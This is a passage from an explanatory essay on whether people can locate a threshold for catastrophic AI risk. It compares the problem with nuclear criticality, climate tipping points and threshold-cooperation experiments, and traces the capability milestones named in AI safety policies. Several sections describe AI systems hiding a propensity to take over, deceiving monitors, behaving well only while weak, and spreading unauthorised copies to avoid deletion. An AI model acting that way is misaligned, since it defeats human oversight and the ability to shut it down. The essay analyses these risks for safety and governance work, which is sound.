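If a crossing showed immediately, p would equal 1 − F(m) and the legacy would be zero. Suppose instead that a crossing takes 12 months to show on average, with the same chance of showing in every month until it does, and that a developer climbs five of the ten rungs at one a month. If nothing has gone wrong by the fifth rung, the probability that the threshold lay in those five rungs has fallen only from 50% to 46%. It would fall to 24% after a year's pause in which nothing went wrong, and to 10% after two. Had the developer taken a year over each rung, the probability would already have been about 24% on reaching the fifth. Two developers at the same rung with the same clean record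 can therefore have quite different probabilities of having crossed the threshold, depending on how quickly they climbed.

AI adds two difficulties to this model. Crossing the danger threshold may have no effect until a capable enough system also has the propensity to take over, and such a system might hide that propensity until it was confident of success. Liski and Salanié assume that the delay is random and unrelated to the location of the threshold, which is why each month without a catastrophe is reassuring. If an AI system chooses when to act, people would also see no catastrophe while it waited, so the legacy might hardly fall.

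Liski and Salanié find that what a planner should do on suspecting that a catastrophe is already on its way depends on how much retreating would reduce the damage. If retreating would help a great deal, a larger legacy calls for more caution. The planner may cut back sharply, wait while the legacy falls, and later return to the old level or go beyond it. If retreating would help very little, a larger legacy leads the planner to go further and take the benefits while they last, a response they call fatalism.

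For AI, retreating could mean withdrawing a system or cutting off its computing power before it acts. If this would work, recovery is costly but possible, and suspicion is a reason to retreat. If nothing would work, the planner's best policy in the model is fatalistic when the legacy is high, and few people would want to adopt it. When the legacy is low, the planner's main concern is still to avoid triggering a new catastrophe. Developers can influence which situation they are in by making sure, before releasing a system, that they can withdraw it.

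Even when people can look for signs that a threshold has been crossed, those signs may be unclear. Tankov (2025) models a climate tipping point that can be detected only through noisy measurements, with a population reluctant to cut emissions until it has to. The best policy in the model alternates between strict and lax periods as the perceived danger rises and falls.

### Do small steps reveal the threshold?

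Supporters of small steps can fairly object that these models leave out most of what people learn. In the toy case, the climber learns only that a rung was safe, whereas developers can study a real system in detail. In a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but argued that they could learn from experiments and failures before it. On this view, weaker systems will fail visibly, and the failures will become more serious as systems approach the threshold, so people will find out roughly where it is without crossing it.

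The toy case can include such warnings. Suppose the developer climbs one rung at a time, and the rung just below the fatal one produces a clear warning with probability w, even if the developer starts on that rung. There are no false alarms, and the developer always stops when it sees a warning.

| Chance of a warning on the last safe rung | Average result of the best policy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 4.5 |
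| 99% | 3.6 |
| 95% | 1.0 |
| 91% or less | 0 |

Perfect warnings are as good as knowing the threshold. If warnings are 95% reliable, most of that benefit is lost, and at 91% the developer should not increase capability at all. The required reliability is so high because the loss from a missed warning is a hundred times the gain from a safe step.

Warnings also make the forecast useful. Suppose the warnings are perfect, but each new system may again be one or two rungs above the last. Without a forecast, the developer might jump from a rung with no warning, over the one with the warning, to the fatal one, so it should stay put, which earns it nothing. A forecast lets it take single steps and earn the full 4.5. The same forecast that was worthless alone can therefore be as valuable as any knowledge in the toy case, provided the last safe rung reliably looks different from the ones below it.

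One reason to doubt that it will is that the range in which warnings occur may be narrow. *The Problem* points out that in Go, AI went within about a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned without human games, went from no knowledge of Go to far above human level in three days. Fast progress can still happen in small steps, however. Researchers who paused every hour to test the program could have tested it about 70 times in those three days. They would need to pause often enough and be willing to wait for the results.

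Warnings also have to be specific. If weak and strong systems both cause incidents, another incident is not evidence that the threshold is at the next level of capability. Neither the coding agents that deleted databases nor the break-in at Hugging Face showed how much more capability a takeover would need. A developer that stopped after every incident would never have reached today's capabilities, but one that is used to continuing may also continue after an incident that does show the threshold is near.

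The most serious doubt is that a system too weak to take over may behave well only because it is too weak. *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the example of a colleague who might become dictator of a country. Making him the pretend dictator of a town first would be a poor test, because abusing pretend powers in front of the neighbours is very different from ordering a real army to intimidate parliament.

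This argument is a strong objection to relying on good behavior in tests. It is weaker against Christiano's point, which relies on bad behavior, because some systems may still try to take control too early, or may want something small enough to be worth grabbing at once. Researchers can also build situations in which a system mistakenly believes it could get away with something, though a more capable system is more likely to recognize the trick.

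Much therefore depends on whether AI systems become able to take control before or after they can reliably hide their intentions. If they can take control first, the last systems below the threshold will probably reveal their intentions. If they can hide first, warnings will appear in less capable systems and then stop, and developers may mistake the lack of warnings for progress in alignment. A forecast of how well systems can deceive the people and programs monitoring them would help distinguish these cases. That would also be a capability forecast, but of a more specific ability than the general progress that benchmarks and time horizons track.

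## How do nuclear engineering and climate science deal with thresholds?

Nuclear engineers can measure how close a stack of uranium is to a self-sustaining chain reaction while the stack is still safe, which gives them the kind of reliable warning that AI developers lack. Climate scientists have had much less success measuring how close ice sheets and ocean currents are to tipping points.

### Finding the threshold from below

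When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases two or three neutrons. Each may split another nucleus, escape, or be absorbed without splitting anything. The University of Idaho's *Neutron multiplication factor* defines the multiplication factor k as the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before.

In a chain reaction, k is the size of each generation of neutrons relative to the last. A burst of 1,000 neutrons shrinks to about 5 after fifty generations if k is 0.9 and grows to about 117,000 if k is 1.1. If k is exactly 1, the number stays the same, and engineers call the material critical. Individual neutrons behave the same way on either side of this threshold, even though crossing it changes whether each generation is slightly smaller or slightly larger than the last.

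Below the threshold the reaction cannot sustain itself, but it still amplifies. Suppose that a small source adds S neutrons in every generation. Each batch leads to kS neutrons in the next generation, k²S in the one after, and so on. The total settles at

S(1 + k + k² + …) = S / (1 − k)

The source is therefore multiplied by M = 1/(1 − k), which is 2 when k is 0.5, 5 at 0.8, 10 at 0.9 and 20 at 0.95. M is hard to extrapolate because it grows without limit as k approaches 1, so engineers use its inverse, 1/M = 1 − k, which falls to zero at k = 1. They add material a little at a time, count neutrons, plot 1/M, and extend the line to estimate how much material would bring it to zero.

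In practice the line curves slightly, because k does not rise in proportion to the amount of material. A rule of thumb from criticality training is that k grows as the 0.3 power of the number of uranium sheets in a stack. Suppose this holds for a stack that would become critical at 20 sheets. The last column shows where a straight line through the two latest measurements would put the threshold.

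| Sheets in the stack | k | 1/M | Estimated critical number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.34 | – |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 16.2 |
| 15 | 0.92 | 0.083 | 18.9 |
| 18 | 0.97 | 0.031 | 19.8 |

The estimates improve as the stack grows, and here they are too low, which is the safer error. A badly placed detector can bend the curve the other way and make the estimate too high, so experimenters usually add no more than half of the estimated remaining material before they measure again. Enrico Fermi's team worked in much the same way in Chicago in 1942, when they built the first reactor in layers and used the neutron counts to predict which layer would make it critical.

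### Delayed neutrons and safety margins

Reactors run at k = 1, and operators raise k slightly above it to increase power. They can do this safely because of delayed neutrons. In uranium-235, more than 99% of the neutrons appear almost instantly when a nucleus splits, but about 0.65% come from fragments that decay seconds or even a minute later.

Suppose k is 1.001 and a generation of prompt neutrons takes a ten-thousandth of a second. Prompt neutrons alone cannot sustain the reaction at this k, so its growth depends on the delayed ones. It grows by a little over 1% a second, which gives operators time to insert a control rod. If all neutrons were prompt, it would grow about 22,000-fold in one second. Once k passes about 1.0065, prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction alone, and no operator could react in time. Uranium therefore has a narrow band of k in which the chain reaction grows but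 people can still stop it.

Knowing the threshold did not prevent every accident. In 1946 the physicist Louis Slotin was lowering a beryllium shell over a plutonium core at Los Alamos, holding it up with a screwdriver. He knew that closing the shell would be dangerous, but the screwdriver slipped, the core went past critical, and he died nine days later. A safety margin has to allow for slips like his as well as errors of calculation.

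The US federal regulation *Criticality accident requirements* sets such margins for fuel stored at nuclear power plants. In the storage racks, k must not exceed 0.95. Engineers must calculate k for the most reactive fuel the racks may hold, with the racks flooded by pure water, which slows neutrons and makes them more likely to split uranium. They must also allow for errors in the calculation, at "a 95 percent probability, 95 percent confidence level". For fresh fuel, if a thin mist or foam would raise k more than a flood, the limit under those conditions is 0.98.

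The same rule covers the failure of a safeguard. Many plants dissolve boron, which absorbs neutrons, in their spent fuel pools. A plant may count on the boron to keep k at or below 0.95, but k must still stay below 1 with no boron in the water. A plant that meets all the rule's conditions does not need an alarm system for criticality accidents, although it still needs radiation monitors wherever there is fuel.

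In the notation used earlier, nuclear engineers know T and are unsure of C. Theory puts the threshold at k = 1, and the 5% margin covers possible errors in what they believe about their own racks. AI developers, by contrast, measure capability often, though imperfectly, but have no value of T from which to subtract a margin.

### What would be the k of AI?

In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares use neutron multiplication to explain why smooth progress in AI need not have smooth results. Adding a little uranium can move the multiplication factor k from just below 1 to just above it, and a reaction that would have died out then runs away. They think intelligence has such thresholds too. Human and chimpanzee brains have much the same parts, and the main visible difference is that human brains are three or four times larger.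 Our ancestors' brains grew gradually, but only humans have gone to the Moon.

This is decent evidence that threshold effects exist in intelligence, though it comes from a single case. It gives very little indication of where a threshold would lie for AI, and Yudkowsky and Soares agree, writing that people are "flying blind". Their own figures show why brain size is a poor guide. OpenAI's models grew about a thousandfold in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, by an unofficial estimate of GPT-4's size. That is five fourfold increases, each as large as the increase in brain size from chimpanzee to human, and none gave AI control over people. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that AI may instead be missing long-term memory, a new architecture, or several things that each have to be good enough before they work together.

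They also say that their case against building superintelligence depends only on AI improving until it surpasses people, not on a threshold effect. A threshold matters to them because it leaves less time to act after the danger becomes visible.

Their analogy leaves out that Fermi's team could measure 1/M as the pile grew, which made the Chicago experiment safe. To do the same for AI, researchers would need a quantity that they could measure in weak systems and that reached a known value at the danger threshold. The feedback loop in AI research resembles k, since each improvement helps produce the next, but it determines how fast capability grows, not how much capability a takeover would require.

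A closer match might be the number of new copies that each unauthorised copy of an AI system makes before people delete it. If the average were 0.8, an outbreak that began with one copy would average five copies in total, and at 0.95 it would average twenty. Investigators could in principle count the copies in each outbreak and plot the inverse of that number, as Fermi's team did with neutrons.

They would need many small outbreaks to get a usable average, but would presumably try to prevent every one. The average would also depend on how hard people were looking. Uranium does not react to being measured, but an AI system that expected to be caught might make few copies until it had somewhere safe to put them. Even an average above 1 would show only that the outbreak was growing, and people might still end it by shutting down computers.

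Time horizons are easier to measure, but no theory gives them an end point like k = 1, and the danger threshold may change. The critical mass of uranium also changes with its shape, purity and surroundings, so flooding a storeroom can make a safe quantity dangerous. Engineers can handle this because k depends on all these conditions and its critical value is always 1. AI capability is more like the mass of uranium than like k, because how dangerous a model is also depends on its circumstances, and nobody has a formula that combines those with its capability into one number.

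Engineers' practice of assuming bad conditions applies to AI better than their arithmetic does. AI developers could test a model with the widest access it could feasibly obtain, just as engineers assume flooding. If their safety case relies on monitoring, they could also check whether the model would be safe without it, just as the rule requires a check without boron. They would still have to judge the results without a numerical limit like 0.95.

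### Slowing down before a tipping point

Many climate tipping points have no equivalent of a neutron counter, but theory suggests a general warning sign called critical slowing down: a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it nears a tipping point. Marten Scheffer and colleagues described it in *Early-Warning Signals for Critical Transitions* (2009), a review covering ecosystems, climate and other systems. It is usually pictured as a ball in a valley that rolls back after small knocks. If the valley slowly flattens, the ball takes longer to return, and at the tipping point it does not return at all.

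After a small knock, the distance from equilibrium shrinks as e^(−λt), where λ is the recovery rate, and λ falls to zero at the tipping point. Researchers can rarely knock a climate system and watch it recover, so they use its natural fluctuations. If x is the distance from equilibrium and measurements come at regular intervals, then roughly

next x = a × (current x) + noise

where a approaches 1 as λ approaches zero. Each measurement then resembles the last one more closely, and the fluctuations grow, with a variance of 1/(1 − a²) times that of the noise. This multiple is 1.3 when a is 0.5, 5.3 at 0.9 and 10.3 at 0.95, so it climbs towards the threshold much as M does in uranium.

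There is some evidence that the method works in hindsight. Vasilis Dakos and colleagues (2008) looked at eight abrupt climate shifts in the distant past and found slowing down before all of them. But a large enough random fluctuation can tip a system that has not slowed down. In *Tipping Points: Early Warning and Wishful Thinking* (2010), Peter Ditlevsen and Sigfús Johnsen studied an ice-core record of the sudden warmings of the last ice age and found no slowing down before them. They concluded that random fluctuations had probably caused the warmings, which would make them very hard to predict.

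### From a warning to a date

Peter Ditlevsen later tried to use slowing down to make a forecast. In *Warning of a Forthcoming Collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation* (2023), he and Susanne Ditlevsen studied the system of currents that carries warm water north through the Atlantic. Continuous direct measurements of these currents began only in 2004, so they used records of sea-surface temperature south of Greenland, which go back to 1870, as a substitute. They assumed that the circulation was approaching the most common type of tipping point at a steady pace, and estimated that it would collapse around the middle of this century, with a 95% confidence range from 2025 to 2095.

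A simplified calculation shows how much such a forecast depends on its assumptions. Near this type of tipping point, the square of the recovery rate is proportional to the remaining distance. Suppose the rate has dropped from 1.0 to 0.8 in fifty years. Its square has fallen from 1 to 0.64 and, at the same pace, would reach zero, the tipping point, in another 89 years. If the true rate today were 0.75, tipping would be 64 years away, and if it were 0.85, 130 years. If the rate were 0.8 but the rate itself, rather than its square, fell steadily, tipping would be 200 years away.

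In *Uncertainties Too Large to Predict Tipping Times of Major Earth System Components from Historical Data* (2024), Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues identified problems with simplifying assumptions about how the system tips, the use of temperatures in place of the circulation itself, and gaps in old ocean records that researchers have to fill. When they applied the Ditlevsens' method to different datasets and stand-ins for the circulation, the predicted date ranged from 2050 to 8065. The narrow range in the earlier forecast therefore came largely from choices that the data could not justify, though this does not show that a collapse is far away.

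Scientists also dispute whether the circulation could collapse entirely this century. Jonathan Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Continued Atlantic Overturning Circulation Even Under Climate Extremes*, compared 34 climate models under extreme warming or large additions of fresh water. The circulation weakened in every model but kept going, because winds over the Southern Ocean continued to draw deep water to the surface.

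Researchers can estimate the temperature at which each part of the climate would tip, rather than the date. David Armstrong McKay and colleagues (2022) did this for 16 parts in *Exceeding 1.5°C Global Warming Could Trigger Multiple Climate Tipping Points*, using evidence from past climates, models and observations.

| System | Best estimate of the threshold | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5°C | 0.8–3.0°C |
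| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5°C | 1.0–3.0°C |
| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.5°C | 1.0–2.0°C |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5°C | 2.0–6.0°C |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 4.0°C | 1.4–8.0°C |

The world had warmed by about 1.1°C when they wrote, so it was already inside some of these ranges. The range for corals has since narrowed. The *Global Tipping Points Report 2025* puts their threshold at about 1.2°C, with a range of 1.0 to 1.5°C, and warming has reached about 1.4°C. Scientists became more certain about this threshold partly by watching reefs die after the world had probably crossed it. Learning about the threshold for irreversible loss of control in this way would come too late to prevent the loss.

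Still, climate scientists can state their ranges in a unit that everyone can measure, and they can debate them using physical models and records of earlier collapses. AI researchers have no record of an earlier AI takeover to calibrate their estimates. Greenland's ice sheet would also take centuries to millennia to melt after passing its threshold, so people might cool the climate again before most of the ice was gone. Like delayed neutrons, this slow response leaves time for correction after the threshold is crossed, but nobody knows whether there would be any such time with AI.

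Critical slowing down suggests that AI developers could measure how long people take to notice and undo an AI incident. If recovery took longer with each generation of systems, that would be a reason for concern wherever the threshold lay. But it would be hard to extrapolate from recovery times to the date when AI would reach the threshold. The theory applies when conditions change slowly compared with the time a system needs to recover, so that researchers can observe many fluctuations at almost the same distance from the threshold. With time horizons doubling every four months, a year of incident reports would mix systems whose horizons differed by a factor of eight. Even 150 years of ocean temperatures were not enough to predict when the Atlantic's circulation would reach its threshold.

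### Will people cooperate to avoid a threshold they cannot locate?

Even if scientists cannot narrow the range, governments and companies might agree to stay below its lower end, since all would suffer if the threshold were crossed. The economists Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this with 400 students in Germany, who played a game for real money in groups of ten.

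Each player had €11 to spend on poker chips, which stood for cuts in emissions. The first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost €1 each. Each player received 5 cents for every chip the group bought. Each player also had a separate €20 and would lose €15 if the group bought too few chips. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, but neither was binding.

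When players knew that the group needed exactly 150 chips, eight of ten groups reached the target. The other two failed because one player in each broke a pledge. In another version, players knew the target but not the damage from missing it, which could be anything from €10 to €20. All ten groups reached the target.

Then Barrett and Dannenberg made the damage certain and the threshold uncertain, with every value from 100 to 200 chips equally likely. The players proposed higher targets than before (166 chips on average) and pledged about 158, but bought only 77. Nine of the ten groups bought fewer than 100, so they were certain to suffer the loss, and the tenth had a 93% chance of it. In a fourth version, with both the damage and the threshold uncertain, groups did about as badly.

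The incentives explain most of this. When the threshold is 150 and everyone else has bought 15 chips, a player who buys none saves about €5 and loses €15. When the threshold might be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip after the 100th lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to each player, and the usual payment adds 5 cents. A player who pays €1 for an expensive chip therefore gets only 20 cents of value from it, although it is worth €2 to the ten players together.

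Each chip reduces a player's expected loss by more when the range is narrower. If the range is R chips wide, a chip reduces the expected loss by 15/R euros, and an expensive chip costs 95 cents after the payment. Buying one therefore makes sense if R is below 15/0.95, or about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this cutoff with ranges above and below it in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*.

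| Threshold, in chips | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

With the 145–155 range, the other six groups still had at least a 30% chance of escaping the loss. With the 140–160 range, every group suffered the loss. Halving a large uncertainty might therefore achieve nothing, while a further small reduction could change behaviour a great deal.

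The players in these games faced a fixed range, whereas real negotiators might learn more as they go. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, ran a ten-round version with 240 people in groups of six. Each player started with $40 and would lose 90% of what was left if the group paid in less than the threshold. Some groups knew the threshold was $120. The rest knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, and halfway through, some of them received a warning that narrowed the range.

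| What the group knew | Average total paid in | Groups that paid at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 30% |
| Narrowed to $84–156 halfway | $109 | 40% |
| Narrowed to $108–132 halfway | $124 | 70% |

The precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. The share of successful groups rose from 30% to 70%, but with only ten groups of each kind, that could be due to chance. Only two of the ten groups that got the precise warning paid the $132 that would have made them safe, though that was just $22 a player. Most seem to have aimed for the middle of the range and accepted the risk that the threshold was higher.

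Hurlstone and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people cooperated more with an uncertain threshold than with none, so a warning can still be useful when the location of the danger is unknown. All these players knew how likely the possible thresholds were, but AI developers do not. It is unclear whether lacking this knowledge makes cooperation worse. According to a short review in *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, some experiments found that groups did worse when they did not know the probabilities, and others found no significant difference.

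Students playing for a few euros are a rough model of governments, and a rougher one of AI companies. Cooperation also depends heavily on the size of the loss. By Barrett and Dannenberg's formula, it could hold even with a range of 100 to 200 chips if each player stood to lose at least €95 instead of €15. Permanent loss of control would be a far greater loss than that, relative to what players would give up by being cautious, so uncertainty about the threshold's location might not prevent cooperation on AI. But everyone in the experiments knew that there was a threshold, while AI developers disagree about whether there is one. A player who saw only a 5% chance that any threshold existed would need the loss to be twenty times larger, or €1,900.

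A more discouraging difference is that caution may not add up across developers the way chips add up across players. A player who contributes more can make up for one who contributes less, but if any single developer could cross the danger threshold alone, extra caution by its rivals would not offset its recklessness.

Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that better warnings will get countries to cooperate on climate change, since the signals may be wrong or may come too late for countries to do much. They would rather change the incentives directly. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, for example, restricts trade with countries that don't join. A country that loses more from those restrictions than it gains by free-riding has a reason to join as long as others do, even if nobody knows how much damage the ozone layer could take.

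## Which milestone has been taken for the start of catastrophic danger?

Nobody can measure how far AI is from the danger threshold, so people who write about AI risk have usually named a milestone, an ability whose arrival would mean that the danger had begun. The milestone they choose has changed several times since 1965.

### From ultraintelligence to human-level AI

The statistician I. J. Good proposed the first well-known milestone in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind.

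Good was hopeful about such a machine at first. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. He called it the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later accounts often leave out this condition. One example is the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded. By 1998, according to the writer James Barrat, Good suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction".

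Good's definition is stricter than his argument requires, because a machine would only have to surpass people at designing machines to start the explosion. Around 2000, Yudkowsky began to write about "seed AI", a program that understands its own design well enough to improve it and uses each improvement to make the next. A seed AI could start out worse than people at most things. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the idea and placed the turning point, which he called the crossover, where the system's own work starts to contribute more to its improvement than the work of others does.

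The possibility that an AI could improve itself into a superintelligence lowered the milestone by an unknown amount. By 2021 Yudkowsky was confident that an AI well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann could do this. He thought an AI below human level might also be able to, but he was less confident the lower its starting level.

Forecasters had mostly settled on human-level AI as their milestone because experts could picture it. Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013 about machines that could do most human jobs as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of such machines by 2040 to 2050, and expected superintelligence within another 30 years. Human-level AI was therefore a step toward the danger, which might still be decades away when AI reached that level.

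The milestone of human-level AI also fits real systems badly, because their abilities are uneven. A program that beats everyone at Go may be unable to book a flight. By the time AI equals people at every task, it will be far better than them at many tasks, perhaps including the dangerous ones.

### Abilities that bring power

In a report he drafted in 2021 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Carlsmith named three properties that would make a system dangerous, rather than comparing it with people in general. The first was advanced capability, meaning that the system would outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. The second was that it would make and carry out plans. The third was strategic awareness, meaning that it would understand the world accurately enough to see what it could gain by holding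 power over people. A system could have all three properties and still be bad at many human jobs.

Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives, suggested a different milestone the same year, AI that could automate most of the work that advances science and technology. His reason resembled Good's, since such a system could also advance AI itself. In 2022 he added that AI no smarter than people might defeat them by sheer numbers. He estimated that the computing power used to train the first human-level system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year.

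### Milestones that companies could test

When AI companies began to write safety policies in 2023, they needed milestones they could check in an existing model. METR, then called ARC Evals, had tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 before the model's release that March and found that these versions could not replicate themselves. Anthropic's first policy, in September, included tests of whether a model could replicate and adapt on its own. OpenAI's first policy, in December, counted the ability to survive and replicate without human help as a critical level of autonomy.

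Self-replication could make loss of control irreversible, because a developer cannot shut down copies that it cannot find. Testers can also break it into smaller tasks, such as renting a server or earning money, and test each one separately.

OpenAI's December policy also counted fully autonomous AI research as critical, and from 2024 this became the more prominent milestone. Google DeepMind set a separate threshold for AI research in May 2024. In October, Anthropic stopped using the kind of autonomy needed for replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards and made it a checkpoint that called for more testing. It kept research automation as a trigger, though it has since reworded that threshold. In April 2025, OpenAI made AI self-improvement one of its three main risk categories and moved replication to a list of risks for further study. METR (2025) explains that AI research attracts interest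 because some economic models predict that AI agents doing it could compress many years of progress into months.

By 2026, newspapers were also treating research automation as the main milestone. *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that the people most worried about AI see the start of recursive self-improvement as the moment when humanity hands its fate to the machines. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to create its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. According to the article, limits on computing power will probably slow such a system, at least at first.

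This is close to Good's argument, but the machine only has to replace the staff of an AI company, not far surpass everybody at everything. But a system that could build its own successor might still be unable to take control from people, even if its successors approached the danger threshold faster.

### Too late before the takeover

All of these milestones describe what an AI system can do. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that people planning their careers around AI risk should instead care about what he called the point of no return, the date after which those trying to reduce the risk can no longer reduce it much. Work that only has results after that date comes too late, even if AI does not control anything yet.

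He gave three examples. In one, a developer is still confining a superhuman AI, but nobody knows how to align it, rivals will soon release their own, and there is no time to persuade them not to. In another, weak and narrow AI systems are making so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown, while capabilities improve much faster than safety research. In the third, AI is good at little besides persuasion, but it has made politics so tribal that governments can't take the risk seriously.

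Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, said in the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* that there might be ways to reverse course after AI began to improve itself, but that people might be unwilling to use them because cheap superintelligence would offer so much.

The point of no return can come before the danger threshold. In Kokotajlo's second and third examples, people lose their chance to prevent a takeover while AI is still too weak to attempt one, and AI crosses the threshold later, when nobody can stop it. Any milestone on the list could therefore come too late to serve as a warning. Reaching one without a disaster is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because the chance to prevent a takeover may already have passed.

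The problem with this argument is that the date would be hard to recognise. Kokotajlo allows that people may lose control gradually over several years, and that this may have started years ago. If so, a single date is only an approximation, and almost any year could be a candidate. Political obstacles can also weaken again, as they did when politicians and the public paid much more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

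### How much would a finding of self-replication matter?

In April and May 2023, shortly before the first company policies, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. It published the results in 2024. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were experts concerned about AI, recruited through the effective altruism community and Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

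Before the discussion, the median sceptic put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. Afterwards, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. The two sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain much of the gap.

People can agree closely about what AI will be able to do this century and still disagree by about four hundred years about when it will displace humans as the main force shaping the future. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant an 88% chance, that AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

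The participants also estimated how much various events by 2030 would change their forecasts. One was that METR or a similar group would conclude that the best AI models could devise ways to replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The table gives each group's median estimate of the risk of catastrophe by 2100, first if the event happened and then if it did not. Participants spent about an hour on the first forecast and about ten minutes on each of the others.

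| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: if it happens / if not | Concerned: if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1.00% / 0.10% | 25% / 23% |
| Nearly the same question, answered in ten minutes | 0.25% / 0.15% | 20% / 12% |
| Unasked, an AI writes and deploys software that is better at writing AI | 0.21% / 0.10% | 30% / 21% |
| The computing power needed for a leading result falls 100-fold within a month | 0.30% / 0.10% | 32% / 23% |

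On the hour-long forecast, a finding of self-replication would have raised the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, to 1%, and left the median concerned participant's at 25%. Some in the concerned group thought such a finding would show that dangerous AI was coming sooner. Others were reassured by the idea of evaluators catching the ability in time, or thought the two effects might cancel out.

Self-replication was still the best question for bringing the two sides together. For 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant, one of its two versions would reduce disagreement more than any other question. But in the pair that Rosenberg and colleagues use as typical, the gap would shrink on average only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The median sceptic gave such a finding only a 1% chance, so most of the expected narrowing came from the concerned group worrying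 less if 2030 passed without one.

The tenfold jump also didn't appear when the sceptics spent only ten minutes on nearly the same question. Their median was then 0.25% with the finding and 0.15% without it, close to their answers about AI writing better AI. The study therefore can't show which milestone they considered more dangerous. Its definition of catastrophe also covered only extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, which excludes any permanent loss of control that most people survived.

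No later survey seems to have asked experts to choose between the milestones. METR's 2025 pilot study collected forecasts about the effects of faster AI research, which concerns only one of them.

### Learning or moving the goalposts?

Some of the changes improved the argument. Yudkowsky and Bostrom dropped the requirement that a machine be better than people at everything, which Good's own reasoning had never needed. Human-level AI became less useful as a milestone when AI turned out to be superhuman at some tasks and poor at others. Self-replication seemed less dangerous on its own once people worked through what would have to happen next. METR, for instance, assumed that a replicating system would also have to evade the authorities.

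Developers may also have changed the milestone out of self-interest. They write their own thresholds, judge whether their models have reached them, and save money if they don't have to add safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI both demoted self-replication while their models were getting better at long tasks without supervision. This timing is suspicious but doesn't prove a motive. But if Clark is right, AI will probably reach the milestone they kept by the end of 2028, which makes it a poor choice for a company that wants a threshold it will never have to act on.

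Critics of the developers face a similar charge. The physicist Max Tegmark led a call in 2023 for a pause in AI development, and argued that creating GPT-4 was like driving blindfolded. Companies have since released far more capable models without a catastrophe, and in 2026 he compared AI development to flooring the accelerator with one's eyes closed. A sceptic can fairly ask how many more models would have to be released without a catastrophe before he changed his mind. Tegmark could answer that not having crashed yet doesn't show that driving blind is safe. That is a reasonable point about not knowing where the danger lies, but it gives no reason to single out any milestone.

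Zittrain also mentions sceptics' complaint that some of these arguments assume their conclusion. A superintelligence can outwit people by definition, so nobody could show that one was harmless by testing its abilities. This complaint applies much more to Good's machine than to self-replication or research automation, because people can test for those abilities and could find them less dangerous than feared.

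From 1965 to 2023, the milestone mostly became less demanding, from a machine better than everyone at everything to one that could copy itself and stay running. If people had kept moving it to explain away the lack of a disaster, it should have become more demanding as AI improved. Part of the reason for the decline is that people were answering different questions. Good named a level at which he thought an intelligence explosion was certain, while companies wanted the lowest level at which they could no longer rule out serious harm. Both could be right, with the danger threshold somewhere in between. The only change that looks like a move to a more demanding milestone is the switch from self-replication to research automation, which developers made in their own policies.

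People could make such changes easier to judge by writing down beforehand what they would conclude if AI reached a milestone. The forecasters in the 2023 study did this, and their deadline for the self-replication question is the end of 2030. But forecasters may not keep to what they wrote. The concerned participants often expected new AI policies to barely change their estimates, yet three of them lowered their estimates during the study because governments had started to respond to AI risk.

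## Which capability would first make loss of control possible?

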